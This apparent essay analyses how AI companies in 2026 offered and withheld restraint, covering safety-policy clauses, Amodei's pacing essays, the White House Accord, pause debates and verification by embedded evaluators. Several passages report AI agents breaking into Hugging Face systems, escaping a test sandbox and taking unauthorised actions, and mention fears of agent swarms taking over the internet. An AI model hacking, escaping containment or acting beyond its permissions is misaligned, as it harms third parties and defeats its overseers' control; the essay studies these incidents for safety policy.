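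OpenAI had meanwhile given itself an escape clause. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets rules for three areas in which more capable models could cause severe harm, one of them biological and chemical weapons. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

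Suppose two developers have this clause and safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a third company releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. Both developers can drop to 5 and still be more protective than the third. Each can argue that its own model adds little danger because the third company's is already available. One bad release can therefore lower standards across the industry without anybody breaking a promise. By contrast, the 1930 London naval treaty allowed a party to respond to another's increase only in proportion.

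In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave up its promise to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. That promise, part of its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, depended mainly on capability and evidence, not on what rivals did. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy allows more flexible responses, and an executive said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

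Anthropic would still delay dangerous models, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* takes from Axios. The promise therefore binds Anthropic only while it believes it is well ahead, when delay would hurt its competitive position least, and a competitor can release Anthropic from it by catching up. If two companies followed this rule and neither had a significant lead, neither would have to delay, even though companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

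### The summer of 2026

In June Anthropic's institute for studying the effects of AI published a report on how quickly models were improving. According to Fudan University, the report cited growth in the length of tasks that models could reliably handle, from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. Anthropic proposed a mechanism for the leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, to gain time for work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). It expected to do so itself if others verifiably did. Like Kennedy's offer of March 1962, this offer required no restraint until somebody accepted it.

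Negotiations did not keep pace with the incidents that followed. During an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late July Anthropic reported two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

The incidents prompted an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. Their companies endorsed the letter within hours, but in doing so they did not promise to slow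 down themselves.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for "pacing", deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents (AI systems that act on their own) could take over the internet.

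He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how AI goes wrong. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps, and Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to only the first. It would give outside assessors, whom he called embedded evaluators, "ongoing, employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. He called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian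 ones.

Anthropic offered inspection unconditionally but would slow down only if others did too. In 1958 the Soviet Union had done the opposite, stopping its nuclear tests first and arguing about inspectors afterwards. Amodei's unilateral step made later restraint easier to believe, but it was not itself restraint, because a company can host evaluators and still train models as fast as it likes.

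*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals replied that day. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

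Altman promised that OpenAI would also have embedded evaluators, which he called a "great idea", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before dealing with AI safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the shift towards safety to require sacrifices but thought it worthwhile.

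David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to suit the companies they regulate. His challenge was a reasonable test, since a company that wanted only a favourable law would have no reason to slow down before getting one.

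### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House meeting between Trump and the heads of the industry. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

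The signatories accepted something like Amodei's first step but left out the second, and they did not agree to slow down. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for AI safety. The accord mentions possible future laws, but no signatory's duties depend on what another signatory does. It therefore resembles the distillers' code more than the Washington naval treaty, except that evaluators might detect a breach.

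### Two proposals on one day

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), appeared on 30 November. He rejected a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology promised great benefits. He outlined a law covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, pacing and a speed limit on self-improvement, and listed what Anthropic was already doing.

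The largest item was a delay to pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic had postponed pre-training for its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress on safety was not good enough by January.

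This was a first move with a deadline, but the decision to continue would depend on Anthropic's view of its own progress. Amodei did not say that the company would stop for longer if OpenAI stopped too, or start early if OpenAI raced ahead. Osgood advised announcing such a move before it begins, but Amodei did not, so rivals could not have responded to the part of the delay that passed before they learned of it.

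When a new model "advances the frontier", Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). If a new model made research 20 per cent faster, Anthropic would lose about 3 days of work at the old pace by waiting 14 days, and 12 to 18 by waiting 60 to 90. If the model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 14 days and 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would therefore give up more by waiting as AI gets better at building AI, which is the process the wait is meant to slow.

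Anthropic had moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had held back the general release of some models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). It had also limited its own employees' use of one model. The evaluators now working inside the company included SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do.

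Later the same day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they also wrote that OpenAI would rather give up on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. They thought every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same.

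Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model might score 6. Pachocki had proposed this the week before and published OpenAI's own scores, so rivals could compare theirs. But Altman and Brockman didn't specify the first threshold, who would check compliance or what would happen if a company broke the rule. A rival could therefore agree to the proposal without knowing what it would have to give up. In its offer on emissions, the European Union had at least specified how much further it would cut.

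### What the companies did

The companies did interrupt their work several times in 2026.

| When | Restraint | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| By early September | Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Its two July incidents |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent escaped its test environment |
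| November to January | Anthropic delayed pre-training by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, with no incident |

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced anything similar. Berkowitz saw no sign of such a change of heart in China.

In the first three cases, a company stopped after losing control of its own models. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the August pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reports that OpenAI cited security and alignment concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reacting to similar accidents when they halted within weeks of each other, so the timing doesn't show reciprocity.

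Some people in the industry credited the employees' letter. "Roon", a commentator widely thought to be an OpenAI researcher, called the two pauses a possible success for the letter, but hoped that next time companies would act before models escaped. The letter may have made the pauses easier to announce or longer, but it probably did not cause them, since each company had an urgent security problem to fix. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were ad hoc decisions and that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

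Amodei's September essay cannot have created OpenAI's interest in a slowdown either, because Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) had described that interest three days earlier in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The essay more clearly changed what Musk said. He had refused to join earlier appeals but quoted this one within the hour. There is no evidence that it changed how fast his company trained its models.

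The response to Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators is the strongest evidence that his essay had an effect. Altman accepted the idea almost at once, and within three weeks six companies had signed a text calling for outside evaluators. OpenAI was building on something it had already begun, since it had brought in outside groups to study the Hugging Face breach. But ongoing access is a larger concession than a single investigation, and OpenAI probably would not have promised it that weekend without the essay. Anthropic's first step therefore probably led others to match it to some extent, but in openness rather than restraint.

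Anthropic's delay may have been partly a response to OpenAI. RogerDearnaley noted in a comment on StanislavKrym's post that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn. Anthropic therefore risked less by waiting in November than it would have in July. If this influenced the decision, OpenAI's problems made restraint an acceptable risk for Anthropic without either company needing to make an offer.

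Amodei gives a different account of how one company influences another. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media can have a similar effect. This mechanism works through third parties, as Lodge hoped Open Skies would, and it does not require rivals to trust Anthropic. But Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence, and the mechanism seems better suited to spreading practices that attract staff than delays that lose sales.

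### Leads, inspectors and broken promises

The signs that suggested bad faith in arms control apply to these companies too. One is an offer made just after its maker has finished its own programme. Archimedes, another commenter on the LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one set of models and was about to devote the time and computing power to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. OpenAI's pauses raise a similar question. It had just launched GPT-6 Astra when Altman spoke to his staff in September, and demand was so heavy that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. A training pause would presumably have freed some chips to serve customers.

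Another sign is an offer that preserves a lead. If every developer moves at half speed, the leader stays ahead. That would suit Anthropic if it is at the forefront, as Lotz (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI's plan to cap capability would hurt the leader most, at least until the cap rises, because the leader would reach the cap first and the others would catch up while it waited. If Anthropic is ahead, each company's proposal would therefore serve its own interests, although each also had safety reasons for its choice.

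Anthropic has done more than the others on inspection, since its evaluators had started work by late November. OpenAI promised the same in September but did not specify in its November proposal who would check the limits. Neither Musk nor Hassabis promised inspectors in his reply, though both their companies signed the accord.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a poor record of keeping promises when competition gets harder. In the first four months of 2026, each dropped a pledge to hold back. The United States abandoned its offer in 1955 because a rival had accepted it. Neither company dropped its pledge for that reason, so this is not evidence that the original promises were insincere. Competitors still have good reason to doubt the companies' new promises. Cebul and colleagues found that people believe assurances more readily from a party with a record of restraint. But few rivals will doubt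 that an AI company would resume training if others raced ahead.

Sacks's charges fit some of the facts. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which case they would want a law that binds everyone even if they were sincere. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the rules Amodei wants would protect established firms from competition, particularly the limits on open-source models, which anyone can download. That could be true whatever his motives are. The suggestion of an election stunt looks weaker now, since Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the midterm elections. By then it had also met part of Sacks's challenge to act without waiting for a law.

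### What the restraint cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. It would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese companies. These figures assume that delaying pre-training by six weeks delays the finished model by six weeks. If Archimedes's suspicion was right, the real loss was much smaller.

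METR reported in early November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). By delaying for six weeks, the company therefore gave up about as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks at the old pace. But even with the delay, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before.

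For a rival, the important question is whether a company that intended to race would have done the same. Suppose the rival starts out 40 per cent sure that Anthropic is sincere, as in the earlier example of scrapped warships, and thinks that half of all insincere companies would also announce such a delay. Its belief rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57,

which is short of the two-thirds it needed in the assurance game. If evaluators could confirm that no pre-training was taking place, fewer insincere companies would dare to make the announcement. At one in ten, the rival's belief would rise to 87 per cent. Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, expected that an employee would expose a fake pause, which would also deter an insincere company, though less reliably.

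Investors did not treat the delay as a loss. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November to close at $106.45. One day's rise cannot show whether Amodei wrote the essay to lift the share price, because investors may have been reacting to other news, or to the prospect of regulation that Anthropic could bear more easily than its smaller competitors. The essay also appeared eleven days after Anthropic had raised $81 billion from its share sale, too late to raise the price of those shares. Amodei's first essay, in September, was worse timed for that purpose, because Anthropic had not yet sold its shares and, as Martin notes, AI shares fell that week.

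Amodei answers doubters by saying that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Outsiders can check some of these sacrifices, such as a postponed release, more easily than a delay in training.

OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it had a security failure to deal with, so even a reckless company might have stopped. Its decision not to sell shares to the public in 2026 is better evidence of restraint. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The sacrifice was partial, however, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. On the day it signed the White House Accord, it also launched products designed to let AI act more independently.

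Hassabis and Musk gave up nothing by replying, so their messages don't show whether they were sincere. A trailing company gains time if the leaders slow down, and a leading company loses nothing by praising an essay.

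## Whether an AI developer should stop first or wait for rivals

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay, people who worry about AI had been arguing for a month about whether a company should go further and stop before its rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is his name for the view that safety-minded companies must stop whatever they expect their rivals to do, that their employees should quit, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if others carry on.

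### Alexander's fallback

Alexander's first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause, preferably lasting decades, during which researchers could work on alignment or on raising human intelligence. In case that fails, he wants the safety-minded companies to be ready for Plan C. They would keep building until AI was almost superintelligent, then pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company allowed. They would spend that time on alignment research and release their system just before the careless company overtook them.

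A company that waited until the last moment to stop could do the research with the help of very advanced AI. If it stopped now, it would use up its lead while its AI assistants were weaker, and might have no lead left when it mattered most. Alexander admits that the plan is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if the world does not agree on a pause in time.

He objects that campaigners are sacrificing this fallback for at most a tiny improvement in the odds of a global pause. Plan C works best if the safety-minded companies are far ahead and have excellent alignment researchers. A company gives up its lead if it halts alone, and it loses those researchers if they resign.

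The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) makes a similar case in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Companies can reduce the danger by monitoring training more closely or delaying when something looks risky, but these precautions are expensive, so only a company with a lead and some market power can take them. He argues that if the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, which was recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker promises that his views are independent.

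### A pause that lapses

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution and formerly at several AI laboratories, replied three days after Alexander. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a leading company announce it has stopped frontier training, and perhaps also smaller experiments aimed at improving capabilities. The company would move the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if others did not pause in response. It could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offer to adapt the definition later.

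This answers much of Alexander's case. The company would risk part of its lead instead of all of it, and would keep its researchers and its income from products. Irving says Alexander admits deep in his post that he is arguing against a more extreme version. But a company whose pause lapses may still be worse off than before. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt and then resume from a weaker position, and prefers to adjust the speed of development.

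Irving disputes that a promise to pause if others do is easier to obtain than a pause, even though the company gives up nothing until somebody accepts. To keep the promise, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and he thinks companies seldom do that. For example, a rival might say that it has stopped training while its chips are still busy. They could be serving customers or training in secret. A company that had promised to match a real halt could wait indefinitely for better evidence without breaking its promise.

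Irving's pause has a similar problem, since the company must eventually judge whether others have paused before it decides whether to resume. But while the company is unsure, it has already stopped training and given its rivals something to respond to, whereas under a conditional promise everyone keeps training. If the pause also has a deadline, a company that is still unsure on that date can resume.

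In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He agrees that a global pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he expects that reasonable pressure on companies to stop would help both plans.

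Plan C requires several leading companies to pause together when AI is most valuable and they have the most to gain by cheating. If they had never paused together before, that would be an especially bad time to try it for the first time. Alexander and Irving therefore both need to know how likely one company's halt is to lead another to halt.

### Pausing for China's benefit

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that a pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He would resume only if negotiations failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks it will take many years of slower development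 to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

This argument supports a pause by the whole American industry better than it supports one by Anthropic alone. If Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google kept training, Beijing would learn little about Washington's intentions.

Besides his concerns about authoritarian states and lost benefits, Amodei opposes a pause because he believes companies can build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His concern about lost benefits is partly personal. In his September essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks a leading company has more power to draw competitors towards responsible practices,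 though he concedes that leading speeds up the whole field.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about stopping AI for too long. She argues that if the technology is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it, so a halt probably wouldn't last extremely long. Her argument is stronger against the fear of losing AI's benefits forever than against Amodei's point about delay, since some patients would die while they waited. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), criticizes Amodei's confidence that companies can build AI safely, saying that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

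### The chance of matching that a pause needs

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and considers a three-month pause that lapses if nobody matches it. The company scores each result by how many percentage points it adds to the chance that advanced AI turns out well, compared with continuing to build. A matched pause adds 20 points. The alignment work that its staff do during the pause adds 1 point whether or not anyone matches the pause. Losing the whole lead would subtract V points, so losing half of it in an unmatched pause would subtract V/2.

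Let m be the chance that the pause brings a matching one, and assume that a mere promise would bring nothing. Pausing beats continuing if

20m + 1 − (1 − m) × V/2 > 0, that is, if m > (V/2 − 1)/(20 + V/2).

| Value of the whole lead (V) | Cost of an unmatched pause | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 point | None |
| 10 points | 5 points | 16% |
| 20 points | 10 points | 30% |
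| 40 points | 20 points | about 48% |

These values are invented, but they show how two people can agree on how likely rivals are to match a pause and still disagree about pausing. If both put the chance at 25 per cent, the one who values the lead at 10 points should pause and the one who values it at 20 should not. Someone who thinks the rival would be almost as careful as the developer should pause even if certain that nobody will follow.

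The chance of matching that the company needs also depends on how much a matched pause is worth. With V at 10, it needs a 40 per cent chance if three months of joint restraint are worth only 5 points. If the joint pause would probably lead to a treaty and is therefore worth 50, a chance of about 7 per cent is enough. Lifland's case for pausing early depends heavily on the possibility of such a treaty.

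### Whether anyone would notice and match it

Rivals would almost certainly notice if a developer stopped first. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied to Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. Governments notice too. After Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the spring of 2026, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute, although the model's hacking abilities were alarming enough that they might have prompted the call on their own.

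The evidence on matching is much weaker. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators after Amodei did, but no developer is known to have stopped training because another one had. Gorbachev halted nuclear tests for more than eighteen months without persuading Reagan to do the same. Congress eventually stopped American tests, after a later Soviet halt. If rival AI companies also refused to stop, one developer's pause might still give legislators a reason to restrain everyone. But a three-month pause would probably end long before a law passed.

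The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Even if they are right, each government must believe that the other will hold back, and in a prisoner's dilemma that belief would not be enough unless the game were repeated.

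A company could learn more by testing whether rivals would match a pause lasting a few weeks. It could announce the pause in advance, at a time when it had suffered no security incident, with a fixed scope and outside evaluators to confirm that it had stopped. If a rival then stopped too, without an accident of its own to explain the decision, that would be strong evidence that it was matching the pause. A refusal would be less informative, because a rival might ignore a two-week pause and still match a longer one.

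### How much lead a pause spends

The lead may be too short for either plan. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to spend on alignment. If so, a three-month pause would put the company behind its nearest rival unless the rival also slowed down. Plan C would also have little lead to use. Alexander responds by counting the joint lead of all the safety-minded companies, which is longer, but they can use it only if they trust one another to stop.

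A pause may also set a developer back less than its length suggests. Lifland estimates from his group's model that delaying pre-training by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Amodei's waiting periods before developers use a new model to help build later ones would delay those capabilities longer.

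| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the longer wait assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

In the break-even example, a company that gave up 3 days of a six-month lead would lose V/60, which is less than 1 point even when V is 40. It could accept that loss with very little hope that rivals would reciprocate. But an insincere company could accept it too, so a pause that also stopped research would be better evidence of sincerity.

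Outsiders could measure how much of its lead a company lost by pausing if the company and its rivals ran the same tests on their models before and after the pause. They would also need to know the paused company's original schedule, which embedded evaluators could confirm.

### Whether the remaining rivals are less careful

The case for protecting a lead assumes that the leading company is more careful than the one behind it. CA23 lists some evidence for this among the arguments in Anthropic's favour, including the claims that Anthropic's models obviously misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use and that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 still considers the strategy deeply flawed.

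Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks each competitor can too easily cast itself as the careful one. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares Plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to win the AI race. Alexander's version is much more thoughtful in tone, but Buterin says the two are almost the same, because in both the good side speeds up to stay ahead of the bad one.

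Buterin draws on a principle that Alexander himself defended in the 2010s, that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical debate because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence because a reckless company can use more chips and faster research just as well as a careful one. If five companies each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong.

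In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raises the same doubt about Anthropic in particular. He points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. OpenAI's accidents seem to have been more serious, but Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions. If the same evaluators ran the same tests at every frontier developer and published the results, outsiders could judge how large the difference is. Until then, a company that estimates V itself is likely to set it too high, and so to require too high a chance that rivals will follow before it pauses.

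### Whether a short lead is long enough

Alexander hopes that very advanced AI will speed up alignment research enough to make a lead of a few months useful. Lifland does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. In an August 2026 debate, written up for LessWrong in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, said he expected the problem of alignment to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, who signalled strong disagreement, favours a first move even though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

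The companies would also have to judge whether their research had worked. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026): making more capable AI safely, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back when necessary. Plan C requires all three at once. A company two weeks from being overtaken by a careless rival has a strong reason to decide that its research has worked.

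Researchers could test this on a small scale. One team could secretly train a harmful goal into a model, and another could have a month to find and remove it using the best AI assistants available. Success would not prove that the same methods would work on superintelligence, but repeated failure would be a bad sign for Plan C.

Pessimism about alignment changes both sides of the break-even calculation. If alignment takes ten years, a six-month lead is worth little, so a developer loses little by pausing alone. But three months of matched restraint are also worth little unless they lead to a longer pause. A pessimist therefore has reason to pause mainly to open negotiations, which is close to what Lifland recommends.

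### Whether continuing is wrong whatever others do

Some critics would reject any such calculation because they think it is wrong to build something that may kill everyone, even if a worse company will build it otherwise. Alexander answered Buterin with several analogies, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander opposes war but would not ask Ukraine to surrender. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

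Both analogies concern a side that gives up for good, whereas Irving's pause is closer to a ceasefire with an end date, which Ukraine could offer without surrendering. Pace has a different objection. He imagines a country whose rival is secretly building enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, while a third country builds its own so it can make the threat first and then disarm the rival. He asks whether anyone who had foiled the rival's plan would reward the third country.

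The two sets of analogies differ in where the danger comes from. Ukraine's army does not threaten to destroy Ukraine, so it matters a great deal who wins the war, but it matters much less who builds superintelligence if nobody could control it. Part of the moral disagreement is about how likely a careful company is to cause the catastrophe it fears. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think AI could not be built safely suggests that better evidence could persuade him to stop.

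Evidence would not change the mind of someone who thinks that even a small chance of killing everyone makes the work wrong. A company that stopped for this reason would be renouncing the work unconditionally, as Nixon renounced biological weapons. Rivals might find its promise of restraint easier to believe than Anthropic's, because the promise would not depend on what they did. But they would also know that the company would not start again if they carried on. Rivals who were racing only out of fear might then feel able to slow down, while those who wanted to win would have one fewer competitor.

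## What an AI offer needs before a rival can accept it

A rival can accept an offer of restraint only if it knows what it must stop doing, who else must stop, how anyone will check, and when it may start again. Anthropic's and OpenAI's November proposals contained few terms a competitor could accept, because Anthropic's delay required nothing of other companies and OpenAI's limits had no numbers.

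### Training, internal use and release

A company can hold back on training a model, using it internally, or releasing it to customers. Release is the easiest to check, because anyone can see what is on sale. But a company that delays releasing a model can still use it to build the next one, so a limit on release does not slow recursive self-improvement.

In the wording that Lifland quotes, Amodei's proposed waiting period for internal use covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and an agency could extend it well beyond 90 days. Companies could argue over "significantly" as governments argued over the European Union's "comparable" emission cuts. A developer might also improve its model in small steps and say that none was significant. An offer would be clearer if it named the tests and the score that would start the waiting period.

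Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without better safeguards. Auditors could then count chips instead of judging how dangerous a model is, though they would still have to distinguish computing power used for research from computing power used to serve customers.

Training is easier to measure, because developers can count the arithmetic operations in a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover runs as large as those used to train many existing models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

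A fixed limit loosens over time, however. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 operations today. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit to about 1.1 × 10^23 operations. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research as well as training.

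### Who must join, and for how long

A longer halt has to include more rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A six-week halt might therefore need only the leading American companies, but a one-year halt would also need the Chinese ones. An offer should name the companies it depends on, because a condition covering "all frontier developers" would invite disputes over whether each newcomer counts.

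The draft treaty would last until conditions were safe enough. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that researchers should first have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work for superintelligence. These are sensible conditions for resuming, but a party that wants to resume will probably think they have been met sooner than its rival does. A fixed end date avoids that dispute, but the research may not be finished by then. The parties could instead agree to a short halt that they can renew.

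### What inspectors can and cannot see

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator with an employee's access could read training plans, see which jobs were running on the company's chips and talk to the staff. Managers would find it hard to hide a large training run from such an evaluator, but they could more easily hide a project on chips rented through another firm.

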